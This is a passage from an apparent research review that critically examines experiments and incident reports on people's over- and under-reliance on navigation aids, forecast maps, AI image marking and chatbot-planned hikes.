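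In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022) asked people to correct a complete plan, which is closer to what a reviewer does in an office. They recruited 247 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants assigned trucks to delivery regions to earn the most revenue. A long-haul truck could serve up to three adjoining regions and a short-haul truck up to two, and some goods needed refrigerated trucks or trucks for hazardous materials. Each of four maps came with a plan from a different software "bot", and the plans achieved 100, 80, 60 or 40 per cent of the best possible result.

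Participants trusted the 40 per cent bot less than the perfect one, and their ranking of the bots broadly followed accuracy. Even so, they did significantly worse with each of the three flawed plans than with the perfect one. Frame and colleagues suggest that participants anchored on the flawed plan, staying too close to it even after noticing that it was faulty.

The experiment doesn't establish that anchoring occurred, though it is plausible. People given a perfect plan only had to leave it alone, so they would do better than people given a flawed one even if they had no bias. To show that a flawed plan made people do worse, Frame and colleagues would have needed a group that planned from scratch. Average scores ranged from 72.5 to 76.9 per cent across the maps. If the scores for people and bots are on the same scale and each bot appeared equally often, accepting every plan unchanged would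 have given an average of 70 per cent. Checking therefore seems to have improved the plans only slightly, even though the task had no time limit.

### Unreliable traffic reports and wrong turns

Recommended routes are often wrong because conditions have changed. The Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1998) describes an experiment on this problem at the research organisation Battelle. The 48 participants, aged 18 to 35, all knew Seattle's roads. They crossed a simulated city by choosing seven road segments in turn. Before entering each segment, they had to ask the system whether its traffic was light or heavy. Then they watched a video of the actual traffic.

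Each driver made four trips. All reports were right on the first two trips. On the last two, half of the drivers got wrong reports for two of the seven segments (71 per cent accuracy) and the other half for four of the seven (43 per cent). Drivers began each trip with a 15-dollar bonus and lost between 5 cents and 2.14 dollars for each segment that was not the best choice. They also lost half of the remaining bonus for each segment with heavy traffic.

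Drivers' trust fell after wrong reports and recovered after correct ones, but less fully in the group whose reports were 43 per cent accurate. In that group, drivers' confidence in their own judgement came to exceed their trust in the system. Drivers also asked for more reports when some were wrong, about 35 per trip instead of 27, but the additional reports came from the same unreliable source and so were not an independent check.

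Drivers lost more money on the trips with wrong reports, but this is a poor measure of over-reliance because a driver in an unfamiliar city who hears that a road is clear cannot check before getting there. The wrong reports also always came after the correct ones, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison. The report's recommendation of accuracy above 71 per cent is at best a rough guide, because the experiment tested only two levels of inaccuracy and the cost of an error depended on the rules for the bonus.

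Drivers also showed signs of relying too little on the reports. Half of the trips were in Seattle and half were in an invented "New City", which had the same road network rotated by a quarter turn. With completely accurate reports, drivers lost an average of 10.34 dollars per trip in Seattle and 8.67 dollars in New City. They asked for about as many reports in both, so they made worse use of the information in Seattle. The Federal Highway Administration's researchers suspect that drivers gave too much weight to what they already believed about Seattle's traffic.

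An instruction that drivers can see is wrong is a better test of commission errors. *Impact of Device Reliability and Route Exposure on Navigational Performance*, by Kennedy, Bliss and Nunes, summarises such an experiment, which Kennedy and Bliss published in 2013. In a driving simulator, a navigation aid gave participants five correct directions and then directed them to make an illegal left turn. Despite clear signs, 79.5 per cent turned. Of those who turned, 72.7 per cent (about 58 per cent of all participants) said they did so because of the device.

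The higher figure overstates the device's influence if some drivers would have turned left anyway. The lower figure depends on people's own later explanations. The 2013 paper's title refers to "inattentional blindness", a failure to notice something in plain view, so some drivers may never have noticed the signs. That would still count as over-reliance, since they could have looked, but it would differ from seeing a sign and trusting the device instead.

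In their own experiment, Kennedy and colleagues tested whether a stated reliability figure changes behaviour. Forty-one students played ambulance drivers who had to collect three patients, after studying the route for 12 minutes. Each student drove twice, once after hearing that the navigation aid was 75 per cent reliable and once after hearing 95 per cent. The stated reliability made no significant difference to speed, distance, time or success, but the estimated difference in driving time is imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 61 seconds in one direction to 114 seconds in the other, on a drive of about eight minutes.

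Students did much better on the second drive. Fifteen of the 41 ran out of time on the first drive and six on the second, and the average time standing still fell from 94 to 45 seconds. Kennedy and colleagues infer that the students had learned from experience to ignore the aid. But repeating a route would probably have helped anyway, and none of the measures records whether a driver obeyed a particular direction. The aid's fourth direction departed from the route the students had studied but led to another that would also have completed the task, so some students who rejected it may have been under-relying on the aid.

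### Familiarity with the place or the task

Frame and colleagues found that participants who called themselves familiar with route planning checked the plans less accurately (r = −0.23) and trusted the bots more (r = 0.23). For familiarity with algorithms, the correlations were −0.34 and 0.25. These results are weak evidence that experienced planners over-rely more. The participants were members of the public rating themselves, and a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy. People who overrate their skills may also check carelessly, which would produce the same correlation even if real experience had no effect.

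In the Battelle experiment, drivers made worse use of correct reports in the city they knew. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because one concerns knowledge of a place and the other concerns familiarity with software. Someone who knows Seattle can compare the system's answer with their own, even if their own is poor. Someone used to routing software has no particular reason to know which truck should serve which region on an invented map, but may be used to such software being right. If this is correct, local knowledge protects against over-reliance but risks under-reliance, while familiarity with the tools could have the opposite effect. This is a guess, because none of the experiments described here compared the two within one task.

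Other results on familiarity are mixed. The Federal Highway Administration cites a 1991 simulator study by Bonsall and Parry, in which drivers followed advice less as they learned an artificial road network, and another from that year by Allen and colleagues, which found that familiarity had no effect on route choice in a real network. Layton and colleagues saw no apparent relationship between pilots' performance and how much or what type of flying experience they had, but with 30 pilots spread over three versions of the program, the study could have detected only a strong relationship. Parasuraman and Riley, cited by Kennedy and colleagues, reported that experienced pilots kept using malfunctioning automation more often than non-pilots did.

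### A person and a map that disagree

People in emergency work often have to choose between a map and what somebody tells them. In *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, Pearson, Welk and colleagues asked 126 undergraduates to choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. A map showed where roadside bombs had exploded and which areas the enemy held, and by these criteria one route was clearly the safest. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommended a different route based on separate information, and nobody recommended the third.

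Slightly more students followed the officer than the map, but the difference was not significant, and Pearson and colleagues do not give the numbers. Since neither route was defined as correct, the experiment can't measure over-reliance or under-reliance. It did not reveal a strong general preference for machines over people, but this is limited evidence because each student made only one choice and the map merely implied a recommendation. Pearson and colleagues say that it was not true automation.

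Students who felt under a heavier workload trusted the map less, and those who saw more risk trusted the officer more. In an earlier study of 40 participants, Lyons and Stokes had found that people relied more on automation when the risk was higher. Pearson and colleagues point out that Lyons and Stokes varied the risk and measured reliance, whereas their own results concern perceived risk and trust. Students answered questions about workload and risk only after choosing a route, and the workload questions were not very consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha was 0.49). Neither workload nor perceived risk was significantly related to which route students chose.

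Preferring the human source can also be fatal. Pearson and colleagues describe a 2002 mid-air collision in which automated systems told one aircraft to climb and the other to descend. The crew told to climb instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend.

### What simulated tasks can show about professionals

Only the pilots in Layton and colleagues' study were professionals working on a problem from their own job. Of the 20 who could get suggestions from the computer, seven chose the poor route past the storms, so long experience did not reliably prevent this error. But the pilots were using an unfamiliar program after about an hour and a half of training, with no passengers aboard and no dispatcher to consult. The other experiments used students, drivers from a university and its surroundings, or online workers. Frame and colleagues note that professional dispatchers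 might be more motivated to do well.

The stakes in these experiments were small. Liu and colleagues paid 20 cents for each best choice, up to $6.40 for the session, plus a gift card, and Pearson and colleagues gave extra course credit. It isn't clear which way higher stakes would change the results. A rescue team has more reason to check a route because it has much more to lose from a wrong one, but it may also have less time and no second source to check against. Trained responders might count the people in a queue or the vehicles at a roadblock faster than students do, but they might also be talking on the radio at the same time.

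The error rates are a more serious difference. Liu and colleagues' AI recommended something other than the best machine in three of eight trials, and the Battelle system was wrong for two or four of seven segments. With so many errors, people had good reason to be wary once they had noticed some. Navigation software in daily use is right far more often, so accepting its directions unchecked is more sensible on most trips, but users are less prepared when it is wrong. The illegal left turn comes closest to this situation because it followed a run of correct directions, but five directions in a simulator are a short history compared with years of using the same device.

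For these reasons, none of the percentages can be used to estimate how often dispatchers or rescue crews follow wrong routes. Comparisons between two versions of a tool are more likely to carry over to real operations, because the experiments' low stakes and frequent errors affect both versions. An agency choosing between a flat map and a headset view could reasonably respond to Liu and colleagues' result by testing both with its own staff, using correct and incorrect recommendations.

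## Experiments on reading modelled maps and marked images

A map can mislead people without recommending anything. Readers may take the outline of a flood or the path of a storm as fact and act on it. If the map is wrong, this is over-reliance in the ordinary sense. In many experiments on map reading, however, the map is correct but people misunderstand what it shows. A second forecast would not necessarily help, because they might misread it in the same way.

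### What the hurricane forecast cone encodes

The US National Hurricane Center has published its forecast cone since 2002. The cone starts at the storm's current position and widens over the following days. To make it, the forecasters plot where they expect the storm's centre to be after 12, 24, 36 hours and so on, and draw a circle around each position. Each circle is large enough to contain two-thirds of their forecast errors that far ahead over a five-year period. The cone is the area the circles cover along the track.

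If the three-day circle has a radius of 100 miles, then in two out of three past forecasts the storm's centre was within 100 miles of where forecasters had expected it three days earlier. The cone widens because forecasts are less accurate further ahead. Its width doesn't depend on the storm's size.

People commonly misread the cone in two ways. Some think its width shows the size of the storm, so the storm seems to grow from day to day. Others think its edge marks the limit of danger, so a town just outside seems safe. But the storm's centre falls outside a circle of this kind about one time in three, and the wind and rain reach far beyond it. If damaging winds extend 150 miles from the centre, they can hit a town 50 miles outside the cone even when the centre stays inside.

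Specialists can also misdescribe the cone. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, write that locations inside it have a 66 per cent likelihood of being struck by the storm's centre. Taken literally, this can't be right, because two towns on opposite sides of the cone would each have a two-in-three chance of being hit, although the centre can pass over only one of them. The two-thirds chance applies to a whole circle, not to each town inside it.

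Before the cone, the maps showed only a line for the expected track, and experts urged the public not to focus on it. PreventionWeb credits the cone with doing much to fix this problem, but it did not fix it completely, at least at first. After Hurricane Charley hit southwest Florida in August 2004, an official assessment reported that many people had focused on the specific forecast track. The assessment is quoted in the *Final Literature Review Summary Report*, which covers research on the cone. The Hurricane Center has also produced a version of the cone that shows possible impacts inland, according to E&E News' *Hurricane Center rolls out new 'cone of uncertainty' maps*.

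### The cone as the size of the storm

Ruginski and colleagues (2016) asked about 200 people to estimate how much damage a hurricane would do at a given place. Each person saw one of five displays: three versions of the cone, a single track, or an "ensemble" of lines that each show one path the storm might take. People who saw any of the cones expected more damage on the centre line after 48 hours than after 24, while those who saw the ensemble expected less.

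The ensemble users' answer is defensible because the storm's later position is less certain, so any one place is less likely to take a direct hit. But "damage" can refer to the storm's size, its strength or the chance that it arrives, and the experiment couldn't show which meaning participants had in mind.

Padilla and colleagues asked about size and strength separately. Their 179 participants, students at the University of Utah, saw either cones or ensembles for two past hurricanes. In the size task, a circle at the start of the forecast gave the storm's present size and a red dot marked an oil rig. Participants had to assume that the storm would hit the rig and choose its size on arrival from nine circles, each 30 per cent larger than the one before. In the strength task, other participants did the same with nine wind gauges. Neither the cone nor the ensemble shows a storm's size or wind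 speed, so the researchers counted "no change" as the accurate answer.

On the centre line, people with the cone increased the storm's size by 0.69 steps more than people with the ensemble, making it about 20 per cent larger. This difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The difference for wind speed was 0.85 steps.

The questions at the end gave a clearer result. Of the people who used the cone, 70 per cent agreed that the display showed the hurricane getting larger over time, compared with 39 per cent of those who used the ensemble. Only 39 per cent of the cone group agreed that the forecasters were less certain about the storm's path as time passed, although that is all the widening of the cone means. In the ensemble group, 53 per cent agreed.

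Padilla and colleagues attribute the difference to what catches the eye. They ran the images through a computer model of visual attention, which highlighted the border and centre line of the cone and the spread of the lines in the ensemble. A border on a map usually marks the edge of something physical, such as a lake or a county, so people understandably see the cone as an object.

Only 3 per cent of these students had experienced a hurricane. They received very little explanation of the displays, and Padilla and colleagues acknowledge that more might have reduced the errors. People who live on the Gulf Coast may read the cone better, but experience in the field does not always prevent misreading. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (Joslyn and Savelli, 2021) cites a 2010 workshop presentation that reported the same error among emergency managers.

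### New errors from showing separate tracks

The ensemble made people less likely to think the storm was growing, but it caused errors of its own. In the wind-speed task, people expected weaker winds at rigs further from the centre line. Their estimates fell by about 0.4 steps per 100 km with the ensemble and 0.2 with the cone. Padilla and colleagues see this as a sign that people understood the ensemble, since the lines thin out where the storm is less likely to go. But participants had to assume that the storm would hit the rig, so the rig's distance from the centre line should not have affected their estimates. They seem to have mistaken a lower chance of being hit for a weaker storm.

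Readers can also misjudge the risk to places that happen to lie under a line. The lines are only a sample of the possible paths, and a different sample would cross different towns. The density of lines through an area is what indicates its risk. To test whether people understand this, Padilla and colleagues showed 43 students ensembles with two oil rigs about 100 km apart and asked which rig would suffer more damage. The rig nearer the centre was always the better answer. A line ran through that rig in half of the trials and through the farther one in the other half.

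When the line crossed the nearer rig, students chose the farther one in 12 of 688 trials, or 2 per cent. When it crossed the farther rig, they chose that one in 304 of 688 trials, or 44 per cent. These are raw counts, and Padilla and colleagues estimated the second figure at 36 per cent using a statistical model that allows for differences between students.

A forced choice may exaggerate such an effect, because people who see no difference have to pick something. Padilla and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 35 other students and allowed them to answer "equal damage". Students gave this answer in about a fifth of trials. They still chose the farther rig in 238 of the 560 trials in which the line crossed it, compared with one of the 560 trials in which the line crossed the nearer rig.

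In a real forecast, people in a town under a line might prepare while their neighbours a few miles away do not, only because of where the sampled lines fell. Padilla and colleagues recommend ensembles for judging patterns and whole areas, but advise against them for decisions about single points. This limits the use of ensembles for the public, because most people look at a hurricane map to find out about their own town.

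Moving displays may lead people to give less weight to any one line. Witt, Clegg and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic ensembles versus cones of uncertainty*, asked people whether to evacuate a town at various distances from the most likely path. People considered evacuation at greater distances with a moving ensemble than with the cone. This should counter the belief that danger stops at the cone's edge. It is an improvement only if the additional towns were at serious risk, because needless evacuations are expensive and may make people less willing to leave the next time.

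### Mistaking a chance for an amount

Joslyn and Savelli regard the misread cone as one case of a general mistake, which they call the deterministic construal error. People take a display of uncertainty to show a definite quantity. They discovered the mistake by accident while testing a temperature forecast. A bracket next to the expected temperature marked the range that had an 80 per cent chance of containing the actual temperature, and a prominent key alongside explained each number.

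Despite the key, 36 per cent of participants mistook the top of the bracket for the daytime high and the bottom for the night-time low. This mistake affected their decisions about weather warnings. Someone who reads the bottom of the range as the expected low may warn of a frost that forecasters consider unlikely.

Joslyn and Savelli then tried several designs to prevent the mistake. They replaced the solid lines with broken ones, blurred the ends of the range, put the key inside the forecast and drew a separate line to show the change from day to night. People still made the mistake at about the same rate. When Joslyn and Savelli replaced the graphic with the same numbers in words, 94 per cent of participants identified the high and the low correctly, and their decisions were as good as with the bracket.

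Professionals have made similar mistakes with maps. Joslyn and Savelli describe a 2019 study in which weather forecasters interpreted a map of the probability of rain. A third of them took stronger colours to mean more rain, when the colours meant a higher chance of at least a trace. In a 2020 study of temperature outlooks, people from emergency management, farming, water and energy explained what the colours on a map meant. Grey marked areas where near-normal temperatures were the most likely outcome, but almost half of these users took it to mean that temperatures would be normal. A planner could similarly mistake dark blue on a flood map for deep water when it stands for a high chance of flooding.

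Habit probably explains part of this, since weather maps have long used colour for amounts. Joslyn and Savelli add that thinking about one outcome takes less effort than thinking about several with different probabilities. They suspect that people settle on the simpler reading before they notice that there is another, and then see no reason to read the key. The experiments provide stronger evidence that people make the mistake than they do for this explanation of it.

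Most experiments can't detect whether people fail to recognise that a map shows uncertainty, because the researchers tell participants this in advance or ask a question that reveals it. For example, "How likely is a flood at this school?" implies that the map shows likelihood. Someone who comes across the same map on a website gets no such hint. Joslyn and Savelli recommend first asking people what they think the map shows. An emergency office could do this with its own staff in a few minutes before adopting a new map.

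Words often cannot replace a map. A sentence can give the chance of flooding at one school, but nobody would want to read one for each of 3,000 buildings.

### Decisions with and without uncertainty on the map

Misreading a forecast matters less if people still make good decisions. Testing whether showing uncertainty improves decisions requires a comparison group that sees the same forecast without the uncertainty. People given a single figure don't necessarily take it as exact. In the temperature experiments, participants who weren't shown the 80 per cent range expected a wider spread of possible temperatures than those who were. Leaving out uncertainty can therefore lead people to rely on a forecast too little, because they allow for more error than it contains.

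The usual tornado warning is a plain outline on a map around the area at risk. The danger is usually lower near the southwestern edge and higher towards the northeastern corner, because of the way tornadoes typically move, but people without other information tend to assume it is about equal everywhere inside. Joslyn and Savelli describe two experiments, from 2014 and 2019, in which maps that coloured each part of the area by the probability of a tornado gave people a more accurate idea of where one was likely.

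The effect on decisions was smaller. In the 2019 experiment by Miran and colleagues, the coloured map made people more concerned and more inclined to protect themselves where the chance of a tornado was above 60 per cent. Where it was below 40 per cent, they responded to both the coloured map and the plain outline in about the same way. Klockow-McClain and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2020, with more protective decisions above a 50 per cent chance and little difference below it.

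This leaves open whether the coloured maps improved decisions at the lower probabilities. If the harm that shelter would prevent in a strike is 100 times the burden of taking shelter, sheltering is worthwhile whenever the chance of a strike is above 1 per cent. By that standard, someone with a 30 per cent chance of a tornado should shelter whichever map they have. The results give no sign, however, that moderate percentages made people more careless than an ordinary warning did.

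Cheong and colleagues (2016) studied evacuation from wildfires. Some participants saw maps of how likely each area was to burn, and others got the same information as text, such as "80–100% burn likelihood zone". When participants had time to think, the format made little difference to whether they decided to leave. Under time pressure, people did better with a map that used warmer colours for higher probabilities.

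A drawback of using colours from different parts of the spectrum is that people agree red is the most dangerous but disagree on how to rank the others. When researchers asked people to rank the colours of the former US terrorism alert scale from most to least threatening, 57.8 per cent gave an order that differed from the official one. A map whose red zones are easy to read in a hurry may be less clear about whether blue or green means more danger.

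In another comparison, about ships and sea ice, Mulder and colleagues (2019) showed people the uncertainty in ice thickness either as one of three kinds of graph or as a sentence giving, for example, a 30 per cent chance of ice thicker than one metre. People made similar decisions with all four formats, but a graph with many separate lines made the same forecast seem more uncertain. Such a display may lead people to give a good forecast too little weight.

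No single format did best in all these tests. Overall, Joslyn and Savelli think that people make better decisions when they have information about uncertainty, but that graphics have no consistent advantage over numbers given in text. Their strongest evidence for text comes from temperature forecasts for a single place, so it is weak evidence about tasks in which people have to compare places.

### Realistic 3D and plain 2D displays

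Adding a photographic landscape to a modelled map could make the map more convincing or harder to use. Chong's *Evaluating the Effect of Display Realism on Natural Resource Decision Making* compared a plain 2D map with a 3D landscape covered in aerial photographs. Participants ranked sites for a land-management project by following written rules about vegetation, roads, slope and rainfall. Both displays contained the layers they needed, and the visible terrain and photographs in the 3D version were irrelevant to the task.

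The participants were 40 students, but Chong analysed data from only 38 because of software errors in two sessions. Half were undergraduates with no experience of GIS or resource management. The other half, whom Chong calls experts, were graduate students with some years of experience in both, so the experiment does not show how senior planners would perform.

The 3D display did not make people less accurate. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the correct ranking, participants averaged 0.92 with the 2D map and 0.96 with the 3D display, which was not a significant difference. Many had perfect scores, so the task was probably too easy to reveal a difference. Participants took longer with the 3D display, averaging 834 seconds compared with 701 for the 2D map. The slowdown was most consistent among novices. Many of the experts turned the 3D landscape until they were looking straight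 down on it, as on an ordinary map.

Only 12 of the 38 participants correctly identified which display they had been more accurate with. Sixteen thought they had been more accurate in 3D, and Chong counts 13 of these, including 11 experts, as mistaken. Chong describes the 13 in one place as more accurate in 2D, but in another as equally accurate with both. Nine of the 13 had used the 2D map first, so they may have felt more accurate in 3D because they had already practised.

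Chong's study did not test over-reliance directly, because the data in both displays were right. A direct test would have put errors into the layers and counted how many people found them in each version. The study does show that an agency shouldn't choose a display by asking its staff which one helps them most. Joslyn and Savelli similarly found, in an experiment on climate graphics, that how well people thought they understood a graphic was largely unrelated to how well they answered questions about it.

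Realism may be more useful when the purpose is to show what a number would mean in a real place. Focus group participants in *Examining the roles of visualizations in people's understanding of uncertain storm surge forecasts* valued seeing flood maps at several scales, together with realistic pictures or animations of flooded buildings. Someone who doesn't know what six feet of water would do to a house can see it in a picture. But the participants were reporting what they found helpful, and Chong's results are a reason not to assume that it also helps people decide correctly.

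### Telling AI-generalised maps from human ones

Cartographers have to simplify a map when they reduce its scale, for example by leaving out some villages. They call this generalisation, and machine-learning models can now do it. Karsznia, Çöltekin and Sundstedt (2025), in *Can naive and expert users spot the difference between AI vs. human-generalized maps?*, tested whether people can tell which maps were generalised by a model. They showed maps to 17 people with no professional knowledge of cartography and 16 trained cartographers. In one task, participants saw the original data beside a simplified map and rated the simplified map from 1, "definitely human", to 5, "definitely machine learning algorithm".

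Karsznia and colleagues reported their first results in a conference abstract, without the scores. Neither group could tell the AI-generalised maps from the human ones, and both considered the AI-generalised maps as good or even more relevant. With 33 participants, the study could have missed a modest ability to tell the maps apart.

Accepting an AI's map without recognising it as a machine's work is appropriate reliance if the map is as good as a cartographer's. But the result matters for offices that expect an experienced cartographer to notice errors. If a model drops a small village that is the only settlement on a flooded road, the simplified map will still look finished, and a cartographer may have no reason to suspect that a machine made the selection. A list of the villages the model removed would make the omission much easier to find.

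### Reviewing images that an AI has marked

Generalisation hides some of the detail in the original data. With aerial photographs, reviewers can usually see both the original image and the software's marks, such as boxes around damaged roofs, because the software draws them on the image. In Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment, an AI similarly marked the cells it had detected in a tissue image, and it calculated the percentage of tumour cells. The 28 experts could compare the marks with the tissue before giving their own estimate.

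Each expert judged 20 images with the AI, half of them under a ten-second countdown, for a total of 560 assessments. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25 per cent as the true value, because one method of DNA testing needs at least that share of tumour cells. An emergency office might similarly send a survey team to every block where at least a quarter of the roofs are damaged.

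In 67 of the 560 assessments, the experts moved from their earlier unaided estimate across the threshold to agree with the AI. The change was right in 29 cases and wrong in 38. Those 38 cases make up the 7 per cent rate of "negative consultations". Because that rate is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, the rate at which experts gave up a correct answer when the AI was wrong must be higher.

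Yet the AI also reduced the experts' mean error, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. That helps someone who needs the percentage itself. But when experts moved an image across the threshold to agree with the AI, they were wrong to do so slightly more often than they were right, which matters to someone who only needs to know which side the image is on.

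The AI may not have caused all of the 38 wrong changes. An expert who estimates 27 per cent one day may well say 23 per cent two weeks later, and pathologists' estimates are known to vary widely on this task. A control group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how often estimates cross the threshold without its influence.

There were 19 wrong switches in 280 both with and without the countdown, but the average error in those cases was larger with the countdown, at 27.8 points instead of 19.4. The experts also gave the AI more weight when time was short. A measure similar to the weight of advice rose from an average of 0.48 to 0.54. More experienced experts gave the AI less weight, while those who felt more confident during the AI-assisted round gave it more.

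A weight of about one half can be reasonable, because it makes sense to split the difference with an adviser who is as good as oneself and works from separate evidence. This AI, however, used the same image as the expert, and it was very accurate on about half of the images but made substantial errors on the rest. The experts gave its worse estimates less weight but still moved towards them. They mainly had difficulty telling the good estimates from the bad ones.

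The percentages do not carry over to aerial photographs. Pathologists gave one figure for a whole image, whereas damage analysts often decide building by building. An analyst may miss a collapsed house because the software left it unmarked. An experiment that combines the AI's misses and false marks into a single percentage can't measure such omission errors. Analysts may also have a photograph from before the disaster or a report from the street, while the pathologists had nothing else to check against. The effect of time pressure is more likely to apply, although Rosbach and colleagues point out that in practice the pressure comes from the number of cases, not a countdown.

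*Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling Through an AI Assisted Interface* (Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2021) reports a more optimistic result for labelling text. Fifty-four online workers sorted customers' messages into 21 categories. One group worked alone. The other two groups first saw the five categories an AI model rated most likely, with their probabilities, and could open the full list. The weaker of the two models put the right category at the top for 44 per cent of messages and the stronger one for 59 per cent. Workers with AI help were faster and 6 per cent more accurate than those without it, and which model they had made no significant difference.

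Desmond and colleagues infer that the workers noticed bad suggestions and did not rely on the AI too much. That is possible, but the practical difference between the two models was smaller than the difference in the accuracy of their first choices. The right category was among the five suggestions for 86 per cent of messages with the weaker model and 94 per cent with the stronger one. With so few workers in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference. A more direct test would compare workers with and without the AI on only the messages where its first choice was wrong. The same comparison would work for images with boxes around damaged roofs.

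## Accident reports from drivers, hikers and ships

In the experiments described so far, people who chose wrongly lost a few points or a little money. Accident reports cover real roads, mountains and seas. However, an accident involving a navigation device counts as over-reliance only if the device was wrong and the person could have found that out.

### News reports of 158 incidents

For *Understanding “Death by GPS”* (2017), Lin, Kuehl and colleagues asked several police departments and national safety agencies for data on accidents involving satellite navigation and map apps, and concluded that no authoritative record existed. They turned to newspapers instead, as public health researchers do for rare events such as collisions between wheelchairs and cars. They searched a database for English-language stories published since 2010 and found 408 relevant articles. After removing opinion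 columns and repeat reports of the same event, they had 158 incidents.

Two researchers trained in both geography and computing then drew up a list of codes for each incident's type, seriousness and cause. They both coded the same 40 articles to test their agreement, then divided the rest between them. Their agreement on technological causes was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

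Crashes made up 90 of the 158 incidents. Of these, 51 were single-vehicle crashes into something such as a wall or a low bridge, 26 were collisions with another vehicle, and 13 were collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist. In another 31 incidents people got stranded or stuck, and in 25 they made a long detour. Seven people drove on the wrong side of the road for some distance, and five trespassed.

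Altogether 52 people died, in 44 of the incidents. Distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents, so the total does not only count deaths caused by wrong directions. One driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map, which a perfect route would not have prevented.

Lin and colleagues also compared the crashes in their news reports with a representative sample of crashes reported to police in the United States. Single-vehicle collisions made up 57 per cent of the crashes in the news reports but only 15 per cent of the sample. They infer that navigation devices lead to different kinds of crash. Some of the difference may come from which crashes get reported in the news as involving a device. A driver whose truck is wedged under a bridge has good reason to mention the device, but after an ordinary rear-end collision perhaps nobody asks about it.

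The coders identified a technological cause in 120 incidents. In 64 of them, the device had missing or wrong information about a road that was on the map. The missing facts were most often physical characteristics such as the road's width or surface (30 incidents) and the clearance under a bridge (17). Roads or other objects that were missing or wrong on the map accounted for only five incidents. The paper's summary says that missing data on road characteristics contributed to "over 24%" of the incidents, but that is a share of the 120 with an identified technological cause. The share of all 158 incidents is 19 per cent.

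### Wrong directions and ignored evidence

These codes describe what was wrong with the technology but not what the driver could see, so they can't show how many cases involved over-reliance. The individual stories are more helpful.

In some accidents, the user had little information for judging the route. A Canadian couple in rural Nevada chose their device's "shortest path" option, which took them along a poorly maintained road. They were stranded for 49 days and the husband died. The words "shortest path" don't suggest danger, and a track that becomes impassable later may look acceptable at the junction. It is hard to say at what point a driver who keeps going as the surface gets worse is relying too much on the route.

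In other cases the instruction was ambiguous. One driver reached a freeway ramp beside a parallel railway track at night, and his device told him to turn right. He turned onto the track and drove along it for ten kilometres until a train destroyed the car, though he managed to jump out. Confusing the two turnings in the dark is understandable, but he had plenty of evidence over those ten kilometres that he was not on a road.

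Checking the screen again may not help drivers notice that they have left the road, because navigation software usually assumes that a car is on a road and moves its symbol to the nearest one. Lin and colleagues think this probably misled people who drove along railway tracks in three incidents.

In the clearest cases of over-reliance, drivers did not act on road signs that were easy to read. A woman heading for a nearby railway station in Belgium drove past signs in several languages and ended up in Croatia. Another driver, whose screen showed only an instruction to go straight through an unusual junction, ignored a "Yield" sign and hit a cyclist. These drivers resemble the participants in the simulator experiment who obeyed an instruction to make an illegal left turn.

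The 17 incidents involving bridge clearance are harder to classify. The device was at fault for sending a tall truck down the road, but whether the driver over-relied on it depends on whether there was a height sign the driver had time to read.

Among incidents where the coders could tell where the driver came from, 78 per cent involved people outside their home region. This is only weak evidence that local knowledge protects against over-reliance, because people probably use navigation more when they are away from home and so would have more of these accidents there even if each journey were equally safe. The coders also couldn't tell where the driver came from in 37 per cent of incidents.

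### Hikers who planned with chatbots

Recent reports describe people who asked a chatbot about a place before going there. In August 2026, three novice hikers used Google's Gemini to plan an ascent of Mount Shasta, a 14,179-foot peak in California. According to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Hikers who used AI to plan trip had to be rescued* (2026), they camped at about 8,400 feet and left for the summit at 3 a.m. on 30 August. They had planned to reach it in eight hours but took sixteen, arriving around 7 p.m., although rangers advise everyone to turn back at noon. According to CBS News' *Hikers rescued from California's Mount Shasta*, the men started down in the dark, phoned for directions an hour later and eventually strayed into a steep canyon. One of them fell and injured his knee, and they spent the night there before rangers reached them.

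The men whose Mount Shasta hike ended in a rescue told a sheriff's deputy that they had relied heavily on Gemini for the route and the packing list. The sheriff's office called this a "critical misstep" because Gemini had advised them to bring far less food and water than they needed. Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, was less severe, saying in Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026) that the information "wasn't terrible" and that the men also had poor mountain sense and made bad decisions.

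The packing advice may have been less wrong than it seems, because food for an eight-hour climb will look inadequate after a night in a canyon. It isn't clear whether the eight-hour estimate came from Gemini. Either way, by noon the men had been climbing for nine hours and could have seen from a watch that the plan had failed. Continuing with it was the clearest sign of over-reliance, if they were still following the plan and not simply determined to reach the top.

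Hikers made similar mistakes on the same mountain before chatbots were available. KOBI-TV's *3 hikers rescued from Mount Shasta* describes a group who reached the summit at 2:30 p.m., saw they were running out of daylight and searched Google for a faster way down. One became separated from the others on the new route, and rescuers found him by helicopter the next morning.

Two less serious incidents on Mount Shasta in 2026 are easier to interpret. *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* (Peterson, 2026) describes a woman who pitched her tent near a "No Camping" sign and insisted that AI had told her she could. Meyers's team also met a man at a trailhead whose AI-generated map put prominent features on the wrong side of a nearby mountain. The map was clearly wrong, but a first-time visitor might not have noticed without a second map.

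The cause is less certain in a case from British Columbia. On 3 October 2026, a helicopter team rescued a 16-year-old from a cliff on Crown Mountain, near Vancouver. He had planned the trip with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, and The Daily Beast's *Teen Hiker’s AI Route Plan Goes Spectacularly Wrong* reports that his route was supposed to go up a gully. The search manager said that the AI had directed him onto dangerous terrain. But NDTV's *16-Year-Old Hiker Rescued After AI-Planned Route Leaves Him Stranded On Cliff* reports that the teenager, who had thought he was somewhere else, did not blame the AI and said that entering the climbing area was his own mistake.

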